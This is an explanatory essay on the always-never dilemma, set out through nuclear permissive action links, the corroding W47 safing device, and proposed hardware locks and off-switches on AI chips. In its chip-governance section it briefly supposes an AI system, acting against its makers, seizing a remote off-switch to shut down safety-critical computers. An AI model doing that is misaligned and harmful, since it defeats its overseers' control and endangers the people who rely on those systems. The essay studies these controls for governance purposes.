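# The always-never dilemma in nuclear weapons control and in locks on AI chips

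## What "always" and "never" demand of a weapon and of a chip

The always-never dilemma is a conflict between two demands that governments place on nuclear weapons. A weapon should always work when a legitimate authority orders its use, even after a surprise attack has killed commanders and cut communications. It should never explode by accident or work for anyone without that authority. Most devices that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. A coded lock on a warhead stops a thief, but it also stops a crew that has a valid order but hasn't received the code.

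Engineers and policy researchers have more recently proposed locks for AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies build and run AI models. A chip lock is hardware or firmware (the low-level software inside a device) that stops or limits a chip unless certain conditions hold. It would have to let permitted computation run and stop forbidden computation, a pair of demands similar to the one American weapons designers have worked under for decades. Most mechanisms for enforcing rules on chips are still policy proposals rather than buildable circuits, according to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026).

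### The dilemma and the demand for civilian control

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), his study of civilian control over American nuclear weapons. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a survey of launch procedures in nuclear-armed states, finds that each state balances the two demands differently and has changed that balance over time. A state that leans towards "always" accepts a greater risk of unauthorised use. At the extreme, it might build a "dead hand", a system meant to launch missiles even if the country's leaders are dead.

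The political scientist Scott Sagan took up the phrase in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a book about accidents and organisations in the American nuclear forces. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a post by the blogger Milan, transcribes the passage. Sagan wrote that, for "always", politicians wanted forces that could destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice on any day of the year, whether the United States struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic attack. For "never", they wanted no serious accidents, accidental detonations or unauthorised use. Sagan thought this amounted to asking for the impossible. He concluded that the military had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected, and he attributed its failures to the inherent limits of organisational safety rather than incompetence.

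Feaver later added a third demand, civilian control. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 book chapter, Feaver and Geers describe the three demands as a "trilemma" and say that nuclear weapons require far more civilian control than conventional weapons do. Their main example is pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower approved such instructions in the 1950s, and up to seven senior commanders held launch authority at some point between his administration and Gerald Ford's. Pre-delegation protects "always" because commanders can still retaliate if an enemy destroys Washington. But they must be able to issue an order that looks valid to everyone below them, without a coded lock to stop them, so they could also pass off an unauthorised order as a real one.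 Feaver and Geers conclude that pre-delegation strengthens "always" but weakens both "never" and civilian control, and that it depends on the integrity of the people who hold the authority.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish between authority, which is legal and political, and ability, which is physical. Locks control only ability. They cannot check whether a lawful order is wise or based on good information. On 9 November 1979 the American air defence command reported a large Soviet attack that did not exist; Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, traces the alarm to a software fault. If the president had ordered retaliation that night, a perfect lock would have opened, because the order would have been genuine. The dilemma concerns how faithfully weapons follow orders, so it does not cover a disaster caused by a genuine order based on a false alarm.

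### Safety and use control

The word "never" covers three events. A weapon might detonate by accident, in a plane crash or a fire. Someone might steal it and try to set it off. Or the country's own forces, who hold the weapon lawfully and know how to operate it, might use it without orders. Protection against accidents is called safety. Protection against the other two is part of use control, the devices and procedures that prevent unauthorised use and permit authorised use.

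A device can be good at preventing accidents and useless against unauthorized use, or the reverse. A switch that stays open until a trained officer closes it may protect the weapon in a crash, but it offers no protection from that officer. A coded lock that stops the officer may do nothing about lightning that reaches the detonators by another path. Unlike a fire, a thief will look for a lock's weak point, and an insider may already know where it is.

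"Always" requires that the battery, arming circuit, fuse and missile all work, and that the order arrives along with any codes. Lewis and Tertrais separate authentication codes, which prove that the sender is entitled to give the order, from enabling codes, which unlock a missile or warhead. A lock makes both requirements harder to guarantee, because it is one more component that can break and its code is one more message that has to get through. Davis recalls that Cold War analysts judged American retaliation to be assured, but people still worried that an attack might paralyse the command system. That worry gave commanders an argument for launching early.

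From here on, an always failure is an authorised use that the device prevents, and a never failure is an unauthorised or accidental use that it allows.

### Two probabilities and the arithmetic of locks

Two numbers describe how well a device meets the demands. Let *a* be the probability that the device works when its use is authorised, and *u* the probability that it works when its use is not authorised. A perfect device has *a* = 1 and *u* = 0. The rate of always failures is 1 − *a*, and the rate of never failures is *u*. Either number is easy to perfect alone. A dummy warhead has *u* = 0, and a warhead with no lock has a high *a*.

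Both probabilities are conditional, so each must be multiplied by the number of relevant occasions to get the expected number of failures. A warhead that will not work may sit in a bunker for thirty years without anyone noticing, because nobody has ordered its use. A weapon also has a separate *u* for a crash, a thief and a disloyal crew.

Designers can combine locks in series, so that every lock must open before the device works, or in parallel, so that any one is enough. Suppose two independent locks each open 99% of the time when use is authorised and 0.1% of the time when it is not. In series, the device works with probability 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 when authorised and 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, when not. In parallel, the device stays shut only if both locks do, so it works with probability 1 − 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9999 when authorised and 1 − 0.999 × 0.999, or about 0.002, when not.

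| Arrangement | Works when authorised (*a*) | Works when not authorised (*u*) |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two locks, both must open | 98.01% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two locks, either suffices | 99.99% | about 1 in 500 |
| Three locks, any two must open | 99.97% | about 3 in 1,000,000 |

The series arrangement cuts never failures a thousandfold and roughly doubles always failures. The parallel arrangement cuts always failures a hundredfold and roughly doubles never failures. Each makes sense for someone who cares mostly about the kind of failure it reduces. In the last row, three locks with a two-out-of-three rule produce fewer failures of both kinds than a single lock. In theory, then, enough locks and a sensible voting rule could make the dilemma almost disappear, though they would add cost, weight and complexity.

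These figures assume that the locks fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each lock's wrong openings have a cause that also opens the other lock, such as a code shared by both. Two locks in series then open wrongly about once in 10,000 attempts rather than once in a million. Shared causes also make the parallel arrangement less reliable. If a tenth of the failures to open come from a shared power supply or radio link, the pair works about 99.9% of the time instead of 99.99%. Engineers call these common-mode failures. Davis argues that the American command system should put redundancy and the avoidance of such failures ahead of cost-effectiveness.

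Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes extending the series arrangement to thousands of small circuits on one chip, called security blocks. Each would control an essential part of the chip's work and halt it without recent authorisation. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual rule of computer security, that an attacker needs to succeed only once. But using so many blocks also makes the chip more likely to fail a legitimate user. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly blocking authorised work, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail. The blocks would also not be independent locks if they were all copies of one circuit, since a mathematical flaw in their shared method of checking signatures would open them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs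 on one chip, with different cryptographic methods and, in some blocks, no cryptography.

Against people, *u* depends on the attacker as well as the lock. A thief with a 0.1% chance per attempt, and no limit on attempts, has a 63% chance of success within a thousand attempts. Thieves also learn from failure. Anyone who gives a figure for *u* therefore has to state who is trying, with what tools and for how long.

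### AI chips, training runs and FLOP

An AI chip performs a large number of simple arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Developers use such chips to train models and to run them. In a training run, the chips process large quantities of data and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs some task well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. One inference takes very little computation compared with training, but a popular model runs constantly for many users.

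The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The paper assumes that an H100 chip in practice delivers about 30% of its peak of 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take one H100 more than 10,000 years and 40,000 of them a little over three months. Large runs therefore use thousands of chips working in step.

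This concentration makes a FLOP threshold attractive to regulators, because it covers a few very large runs and leaves nearly everyone else alone. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other proposals would prohibit computation above a threshold instead of requiring developers to report it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, suggests a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output, and a separate limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running it.

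A threshold is only a proxy for danger. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance every year. A chip lock that enforced a threshold perfectly would still let through a dangerous model trained below it. That would be a fault in the rule, much as the 1979 alarm was a fault in the information, and the lock's two error rates would not reflect it.

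What a lock should permit and forbid depends on the proposal. Some locks would depend on who holds the chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), centres on a security module that blocks a chip without valid firmware and, where the rules require one, an up-to-date operating licence (a signed, limited permission to go on computing). A smuggled chip would stop, whatever its new owner wanted to compute. Other locks would depend on what the chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) lists limits on total training computation among the rules that a processor beside the chip could enforce. This approach fits a treaty drafted by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025),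 which would restrict the scale of training and preserve access to current, safe applications. A lock serving that treaty would have to stop a forbidden training run while allowing ordinary inference on the same chips.

Both halves of "always" apply to chips, since the chip has to function and its permission has to arrive. Petrie includes both "never" and "always" in his security goals. The blocks must stop unauthorised use, and nobody should be able to exploit them to block legitimate use. His version of "never" is looser than the nuclear one, under which even a few unlocked warheads would be a catastrophe. He aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, because a few unlocked chips cannot train a leading model. "Always" is more demanding for chips than for warheads, because customers use chips all day. If 10,000 chips work in step, and each lock wrongly stops its chip once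 in 10,000 days, the training run is interrupted an average of once a day.

### Comparisons with permissive action links

Chip controls were compared to nuclear controls early on, though not all of the comparisons concerned locks. In a January 2024 press article on the think tank's site, Tim Fist, who co-wrote the CNAS report, defended controls on chips by citing the network of seismometers that detects underground nuclear tests above a certain size (CNAS 2024). This is an analogy with verification, because a seismometer detects a violation only after the fact. It cannot prevent a violation or disable a permitted activity by mistake.

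A month later Sastry, Heim and colleagues made the comparison with weapon locks explicit. They discussed a proposal to divide control over the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, which might include government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Chips would begin a large workload only after these parties had signed it cryptographically. To show that the idea was less drastic than it looked, Sastry and colleagues pointed to permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In their account PALs require several authorised people to take part, which reduces the risk of error or malice and makes decisions more accountable.

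They called multiparty control speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it. They cited PALs only as a precedent for the principle that a dangerous technology can need more than one person's consent. The passage doesn't show that such a lock would work on a chip, or how many always failures it would cause. Its description of PALs is also a little loose. A PAL is a lock with a code, and the need for several people comes from the two-person rule, a procedure that Lewis and Tertrais find at many points in the chain of command, with or without a PAL. The lock and the rule can be combined, as when two officers each hold half of a code.

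Sastry and colleagues said more about the dangers. Every party with a veto gains a great deal of power, because it can block desirable work as well as harmful work. Vetoes add up in the same way as locks in series. If five parties must all sign, and each independently approves a legitimate run 95% of the time, only 77% of legitimate runs go ahead. The signatories also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, and developers will want to keep some of those details secret. Remote off-switches in general also create a risk of deliberate always failures. The paper warns that criminals, or an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, might seize one and shut down computers on which people's safety depends.

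PALs also feature in the debate over how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider weapons with built-in limits that would prevent their use in a first strike, and cite PALs as evidence that states can credibly lock some of their weapons. They add that a PAL constrains whether an individual can launch a weapon, but not whether the military as a whole can. The state that owns the warhead also controls the codes. This qualification matters just as much for chips, because many chip locks would have to work against the chip's owner, who has it in a data centre, can open the case, and may have a government's resources for defeating the lock.

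## The Polaris W47 warhead: a safety device that could disable the weapon

The W47 was the thermonuclear warhead of the first Polaris missiles, which American submarines carried from 1960. Its designers, at the Livermore laboratory in California, gave it a mechanical device to keep an accident from causing a nuclear explosion. The device corroded in service, and in many warheads it no longer moved fully out of the way during arming, which made those warheads duds. A part added to meet the "never" requirement had made warheads fail the "always" requirement in the force that the United States was counting on to retaliate after a surprise attack.

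*Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture, and the Role of Nuclear Testing* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) gives the fullest official account of the fault. Miller, Brown and Alonso worked at the laboratory and were arguing against tighter limits on nuclear tests, so they had a reason to emphasize faults that tests had helped to fix.

### One-point safety

A thermonuclear warhead has two stages. The first, called the primary, is a small fission bomb in which high explosive surrounds a plutonium core. In normal use the explosive squeezes the core evenly from all sides. In a fire, crash or fall, it is more likely to start detonating at one point and push the core from one side. A primary is one-point safe if a detonation starting at any single point in the explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. Such a detonation may still scatter plutonium over a wide area.

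The United States set a numerical standard for this in 1968: if the explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of high explosive must be less than one in a million (Kidder, *Report to Congress*, 1991). The US Department of Defense still uses both figures. The four-pound threshold is older than the probability. *Nuclear Weapon Safety* (1961), a report by Sandia Corporation, the laboratory responsible for the weapons' non-nuclear parts, already treated it as the customary meaning of "significant".

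Nobody can confirm by experiment that a warhead meets the one-in-a-million standard. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million one-point detonations without an excessive yield, and Miller and colleagues say a weapon type usually undergoes fewer than ten nuclear tests over its whole life. Designers therefore rely on calculations checked against a few tests, and a better calculation can overturn an earlier conclusion. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB*, the physicist Frank von Hippel read a 1990 expert panel report as hinting that new three-dimensional computer models had shown that some American warheads, probably artillery shells, did not meet the standard.

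### Why the W47 needed a moving part

Polaris needed a warhead small enough for a missile that would fit inside a submarine. The first version of the W47 weighed about 330 kilograms, measured 46 centimetres across and had a design yield of 600 kilotons. The Livermore laboratory's magazine, Science & Technology Review, traces the small, light designs of most later American strategic warheads to the W47.

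Small size can make one-point safety harder to achieve. Von Hippel explains that an artillery shell, being narrow, cannot compress its core as effectively as a wider weapon, so the core has to start out closer to the state in which a chain reaction runs away. The W47 was much wider than a shell, but its designers also worked under tight limits on size and weight.

Their tests gave mixed results. Tri-Valley CAREs (2025), a group that campaigns against Livermore's weapons work, lists a one-point test of an early W47 primary on 23 September 1958. It yielded the equivalent of a few pounds of TNT, which counted as a success. A later test that autumn yielded about 100 tons, some 50,000 times the four-pound threshold. The United States then stopped testing under a moratorium that lasted until 1961. Livermore had not made the primary safe by design alone, and it could no longer run the tests it needed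 to do so.

The B28 bomb shows how the alternatives might have disrupted deployment. During the moratorium, scientists reanalysed the B28's test data and realised that the one-point tests had not covered the worst case. According to Miller and colleagues, production and delivery slowed drastically and Strategic Air Command put missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. The B28's designers were able to fix the problem because a test from before the moratorium had already given them data on a safer design. Livermore had no such data for the W47, so it added a mechanical safing device.

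In von Hippel's example of such a device, a neutron-absorbing wire sits in the hollow centre of the plutonium core until a mechanism withdraws it shortly before the warhead reaches its target. Neutrons carry the chain reaction, so an accidental detonation cannot produce a significant yield while the wire is in place. The W47 had a device of this kind. It guarded only against accidents, because the normal arming sequence withdrew the wire no matter who started it, and the submarines had no coded locks to stop an unauthorised launch.

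The device was a lock in series with the rest of the weapon, so the warhead would work only if the mechanism withdrew and everything else worked too. If everything else works 95% of the time and the mechanism withdraws 99% of the time, the warhead works about 94% of the time, a small loss of reliability in exchange for protection against a 100-ton accident. If the mechanism withdraws only half the time, the warhead works less than 48% of the time.

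The device also added a safety requirement. Sandia Corporation pointed out that if a weapon is inherently one-point safe, engineers need only prevent premature electrical arming. If one-point safety depends on a device, they must also keep that device from operating early, because the weapon would then be unprotected if a fire or a blow occurred.

The W47's designers were not reckless to choose mechanical safing. Other warheads had used it successfully, and Miller and colleagues say the designers had every confidence in the weapon. The choice also fits the priorities that the Defense Department had set for warheads by 1987. Nuclear safety came first and operational reliability fourth, with size and weight, and protection against scattering plutonium, in between. Where requirements conflicted, designers had to favour the higher-ranked one.

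### What failed, and in how many warheads

Chemical corrosion damaged the safing mechanism. Miller and colleagues report that in a large number of the warheads sampled, the mechanism "would not fully complete its arming operation". They inferred that a large fraction of all W47s would be duds and that the number was rising as the warheads aged. They also describe two separate problems with the W47, corrosion of the fissile material and vulnerability to the effects of enemy missile defences.

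They give no percentage. Other accounts of the warhead put the expected failures at 50 to 75%, a range usually credited to a 1994 article by John Harvey and Stefan Michalowski on the safety of the Trident missile. There is also a claim, without a clear source, that three-quarters of the later, higher-yield version were unusable in 1966. The two figures may describe different versions or different years, and the fault worsened over time, so there may never have been one correct number. Small samples would also make any estimate imprecise. If five warheads out of ten fail inspection, the true share of duds could plausibly be between about 19% and 81%.

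The dates are just as imprecise. Miller and colleagues say only that corrosion "eventually" caused the problem. The 1966 figure implies that the Navy knew of a serious fault by then, about six years after the first patrol, and repairs reportedly continued for some time afterwards. The W47 left service in 1974.

Weapons scientists disagreed about what the W47's problems showed. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a Livermore paper answering a 1983 report by J. W. Rosengren, argued that the W47 and two other warheads of the period had entered the stockpile without adequate testing. On that view, their problems were weak evidence of how a test ban would affect properly tested weapons. Miller and colleagues replied that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because testing every condition is impractical and some important conditions are unknown in advance.

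For finding the fault in the safing device, the kind of test mattered more than the number. The moratorium banned nuclear explosions but not bench tests of the mechanism, which engineers could run as often as they liked. But the fault came from years of corrosion, and Livermore developed the warhead in about three years. Even a full programme of nuclear tests on new warheads could have missed it. The moratorium contributed to the problem earlier, by leaving Livermore dependent on a moving part.

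### A silent fault shared by a whole type

A dud W47 looked the same as a working one, and crews on patrol had no occasion to discover the fault. By contrast, a serious failure of the "never" requirement, such as an accidental nuclear detonation, would be obvious immediately.

On 6 May 1962 the submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris missile with a live warhead into the Pacific. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* presents this as a full demonstration of the system, and Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, notes that the warhead worked perfectly despite its troublesome safing mechanism. But one success is very weak evidence about the fault rate, because even if half the warheads had been duds, the shot would still have had an even chance of succeeding. The warheads were also new in 1962, and critics objected that technicians had modified this one before the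 test, so it may not have represented the stockpile.

Kidder counted no serious nuclear weapon accidents involving Polaris or the submarine missiles that followed it up to 1991. As far as the public record shows, the device never had to prevent a nuclear yield in an accident. That doesn't make the device a mistake, but experience could not show whether its protection justified the duds it caused.

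Military planners normally guard against duds by assigning more than one warhead to an important target. If they believe that 5% of warheads are duds and that the faults are unrelated, they expect two warheads to both fail 0.25% of the time. If the real share is 50%, both fail 25% of the time, a hundred times as often, and if it is 75%, both fail 56% of the time. A planner who knew the true rate could compensate with more warheads. At 50%, five per target would reduce the chance of total failure to about 3%, but the arsenal would cover far fewer targets. A planner who underestimated the rate would assign too few warheads, and the plan would fail at many targets at once.

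This was a common-mode failure, because the W47s all had the same mechanism and aged together. Buying more of them would have added warheads with the same weakness. Bombers and land-based missiles with other warheads were a better safeguard, though even different types can share a fault. Miller and colleagues list seven designs from the same era that proved unexpectedly sensitive to the radioactive ageing of their materials.

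### How sampling finds duds

The American stockpile surveillance programme looks for faults that give no outward sign by taking weapons out of service and examining them for safety and reliability problems. GAO's *Improvements Needed to DOE's Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Surveillance Program* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, describes three types of surveillance test. Much of the work needs no nuclear explosion. For example, an engineer can run a safing mechanism through its arming motion and see whether it finishes. Sampling of this sort revealed the duds among the W47s.

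The rarer the fault inspectors want to detect, the more warheads they must inspect. If a share *p* of a large stockpile is faulty, the chance that *n* warheads picked at random are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have at least a 90% chance of finding a faulty warhead, inspectors need an *n* large enough that (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.1.

| Share of duds | Sample for a 90% chance of finding one | Sample for a 95% chance |
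|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

A fault as widespread as the W47's therefore shows up in a handful of inspections, as long as inspectors operate the mechanism in warheads old enough to have the fault. Rare faults disable fewer warheads but are much harder to find, and a sample of 230 may not be feasible if inspection destroys or uses up the warhead.

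Because warheads age, a sample with no duds is weak evidence about the condition of the same stockpile three years later. If the share of duds rises by five percentage points a year and inspectors examine 11 warheads annually, they have a 43% chance of finding a dud in the first year, 82% by the end of the second and 97% by the end of the third, when 15% of the stockpile is faulty. The calculation also assumes that the inspection can detect the fault. Inspectors who checked only the wiring could have examined every W47 and missed the corroded mechanism.

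### Replacing the primary

Miller and colleagues say the corrosion had no "viable engineering solution", so Livermore replaced the whole primary with one already known to be one-point safe. The laboratory needed a nuclear test to certify the new combination, which it could carry out because the moratorium had ended. The rebuilt warhead no longer depended on a moving part for its one-point safety, which largely removed the conflict between "always" and "never" for this kind of accident.

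The 1968 standard made that solution a rule by requiring every warhead to be one-point safe without the help of a safing device. Designers may still add a device, but they can't rely on it to meet the standard. Kidder thought the rule should be reconsidered. An inherently one-point-safe warhead can still produce a large yield if an accident sets off its explosive near several detonators at almost the same moment. For a sealed warhead, only mechanical safing protects against that. A warhead with a good safing device could therefore be safer overall than one that met the rule without a device. American designers later put much of their effort into keeping stray electricity from reaching the detonators.

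## Coded locks on American weapons in Europe

The W47's safing wire guarded only against accidents. In Western Europe around 1960, deliberate misuse was also a pressing worry, because American nuclear weapons sat on allied aircraft and at bases that allied troops helped to run. The United States responded with the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents whoever holds a weapon from using it without the code. Much of the argument over PALs was about how to get the code to a loyal crew in time.

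### Sealed weapons and thin custody

In the late 1940s crews stored the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb, so anyone who stole only the casing did not have a nuclear weapon. Preparing a weapon took many hours. From the mid-1950s designers sealed the material permanently inside, and commanders, who now expected little warning of an attack, kept many weapons ready for use within minutes. Sandia Corporation warned in 1961 that these changes had greatly increased the opportunities for deliberate misuse. A crew might act on bad local intelligence, or mistake a nearby nuclear accident for the start of a war. Sandia also warned of enemy sabotage, a psychotic individual, and foreign forces taking over the weapons deployed with them.

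An earlier warning came from Fred Iklé at RAND, a think tank that then worked for the Air Force. In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958), he proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves and making more use of environmental sensors, which block detonation unless the weapon goes through the physical conditions of a real delivery. Feaver (2017), in testimony to the Senate, gave spin, gravity and change in altitude as examples. The sensors help if a bomb falls off a trolley, but Iklé's proposal also needed locks because sensors do little to stop a pilot who drops the bomb on a target without orders, when it goes through the same conditions as in an authorized attack. He later recalled that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a single airman could sometimes have set one off (quoted in *Nuclear Explosion*, a post on the blog Isegoria).

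Congress came to the problem through the law on custody, which required the United States to keep possession of its weapons. In November and December 1960 a congressional subcommittee visited 15 nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Some weapons were already aboard allied aircraft on the runway, on quick reaction alert. The chairman, Representative Chet Holifield, described the findings at a closed hearing in September 1962, recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962). He said that custody had, for all practical purposes, passed to friendly nations and that the United States had "just a token custody". One base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the allied commander in Paris. The subcommittee had asked for at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, which suggests that there had been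 too few.

Holifield feared political upheaval as much as crime. He spoke of a "Colonel's Revolt" in an unstable country and cited the recent machine-gun attack on President de Gaulle's car as a sign of how suddenly a friendly government might change. Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist who advised the subcommittee on its tour, had suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands. With this device, rebels who took the base could not set off the bombs.

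President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further deliveries of nuclear weapons to allied forces until plans for coded locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The halt ended before the locks were ready. The *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records a plan to raise the number of warheads for allied forces from about 500 to about 1,580 by that July. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, told Holifield that the warheads would be delivered before the locks were installed. The allies had bought American aircraft and missiles on the understanding that warheads would follow, and Gilpatric and Bundy thought that breaking this commitment would damage the alliance.

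### What Kennedy ordered

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, 1962). It committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them, and ordered urgent research on more advanced devices. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority.

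Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out what a lock might be for. He listed four objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

1. to guard against a psychotic individual;
2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat;
4. to make sure that a weapon was useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

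Wiesner thought existing measures already partly met the first objective. He wrote that the fourth could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He designed the programme around what the best available equipment could do and how quickly the government could install it, rather than around any one objective.

The White House had five options, each broader than the last, with estimates from the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the weapons.

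| Weapons to receive locks | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| The above, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
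| The above, plus American weapons based in Britain and on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the last option. More than half of its cost was for locks on weapons that American forces held, which went further than the locks' first sponsors in Congress had wanted. Holifield complained that locks on the Navy's own ships might cause a pointless "operational obstruction or delay". He wanted a defence against saboteurs, spies and foreign seizure. He said the President's advisers stressed uniform treatment of NATO forces. Wiesner's third objective is a better reason for the wider choice, since it concerned "our own" military as well as the allies'.

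The equipment varied with the weapon. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical lock, which kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Some older bombs could not easily be fitted with one. As a stopgap, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, a part the bomb needed in order to work. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, would be kept in safes that could destroy their contents. The programme had no specific equipment for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire. Its small size made a lock difficult to fit, and it was also among the easiest weapons to capture because units might carry it to the front.

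### How the lock works

Most of what the public knows about PALs concerns the outside of the device. Bellovin, who had never held a security clearance, assembled the open literature in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) and concluded that he still knew nothing definite about the mechanism. He labels his sketches of the interior as hypotheses.

To open an early lock, two custodians connected a portable decoder to the weapon by cable and turned its knobs to enter a four-digit code. Each custodian knew only part of the code, so neither could open the lock alone. The correct code closed a coded switch in the weapon's arming circuits, while any other code left the switch open and blocked the arming energy. Opening the lock restored the normal arming sequence, but the crew still had to carry it out and the environmental sensors had to register a proper flight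 before the weapon could arm.

The position of the switch matters more than its complexity, because a lock on a less essential part could leave the weapon usable in some other way. Several of Bellovin's sources hint that PALs act on the high-voltage supply to the detonators, which a nuclear weapon needs to go off as intended. He draws the general lesson for computer security that a designer should find the one path every use must take and block it.

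Later locks accept several kinds of code. Besides arming codes, Bellovin lists commands to test the lock, change its code and relock the weapon. Changing the code limits the damage when an unauthorized person learns it or a custodian moves to another post. Some weapons also have a command-disable feature, which lets a crew about to lose its position make a weapon inoperable without a nuclear explosion. This serves "never" by giving up "always" for that weapon, which is sensible if the enemy is about to capture it.

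The published categories show how the devices developed. The descriptions in the first five rows come from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, and the last comes from Bellovin.

| Category | Code | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mechanical combination | A physical barrier, with no electrical switch |
| A | Four digits | An electromechanical coded switch |
| B | Four digits | Operation from the ground or from the aircraft; in later versions, a limit on wrong tries |
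| C | Six digits | A longer code, with limited tries followed by lockout |
| D | Six digits | Several codes for one switch, again with limited tries |
| F | Twelve digits | A microprocessor |

Category A locks were used on the warhead of the Pershing missile, and most were gone by 1987. Category B locks were used in several aircraft bombs and were designed to work with a controller in the cockpit. The controller probably did more to ease the dilemma than the extra digits did. It lets the crew leave a threatened airfield with the bomb still locked and unlock it in flight, so the President has more time to decide without leaving the aircraft to be destroyed on the ground. However, the code then has to reach the crew while they are in the air.

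The old equipment stayed in use much longer than Kennedy's schedule implied. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no lock in 1974, when the two countries were close to war. He also says that the army and air force of one of them apparently confronted each other over American weapons at the time. In 1981, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks.

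### Wrong codes and lockout

A four-digit code has only 10,000 possible values. If a lock allowed unlimited attempts, anyone left alone with it for long enough would find the code, so later PALs count wrong entries and stop responding after too many. The sources disagree about what happens then. Bellovin writes that the weapon permanently disables itself, whereas the Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a later version of category B as locked out "until reset". The difference matters greatly to a commander in wartime, because a technician can reset a locked-out weapon, but a permanently disabled one may have to go back to a factory.

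The public descriptions don't give the number of tries allowed. If it is three, a stranger guessing at random has 3 chances in 10,000 of finding a four-digit code, 3 in a million for six digits and 3 in a trillion for twelve. But an honest crew is more likely to mistype a longer code. If a frightened crew enters one digit in 200 incorrectly, and its mistakes are independent, it will mistype a four-digit code about 2% of the time, a six-digit code 3% of the time and a twelve-digit code nearly 6% of the time. The chance of mistyping all three attempts is about 8 in a million for four digits, 26 in a million for six and 200 in a million for twelve.

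On these figures, lockout helps prevent unauthorized use with little loss of reliability. Even the twelve-digit lock shuts out only one authorized crew in 5,000, and allowing a fourth or fifth try would make that far rarer with almost no increase in the risk of unauthorized use.

The calculation leaves out the more likely reason for an honest crew to fail, which is having the wrong code. If the code sheet is out of date or a message was garbled, every attempt will fail, however carefully the crew types. If one crew in 500 has the wrong code, the lockout rate is at least 1 in 500, more than seventy times the rate from mistyping six digits. Without a limit on tries, the crew could ask headquarters for the right code and enter it, but with the limit, the weapon may have stopped accepting codes by the time the right one arrives. The limit that stops a thief would then cause an always failure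 without any fault in the lock or the crew.

Lockout also lets an intruder who cannot guess the code disable the weapon by using up the allowed tries. This is better than a nuclear explosion, but disabling the weapon may have been a saboteur's only aim.
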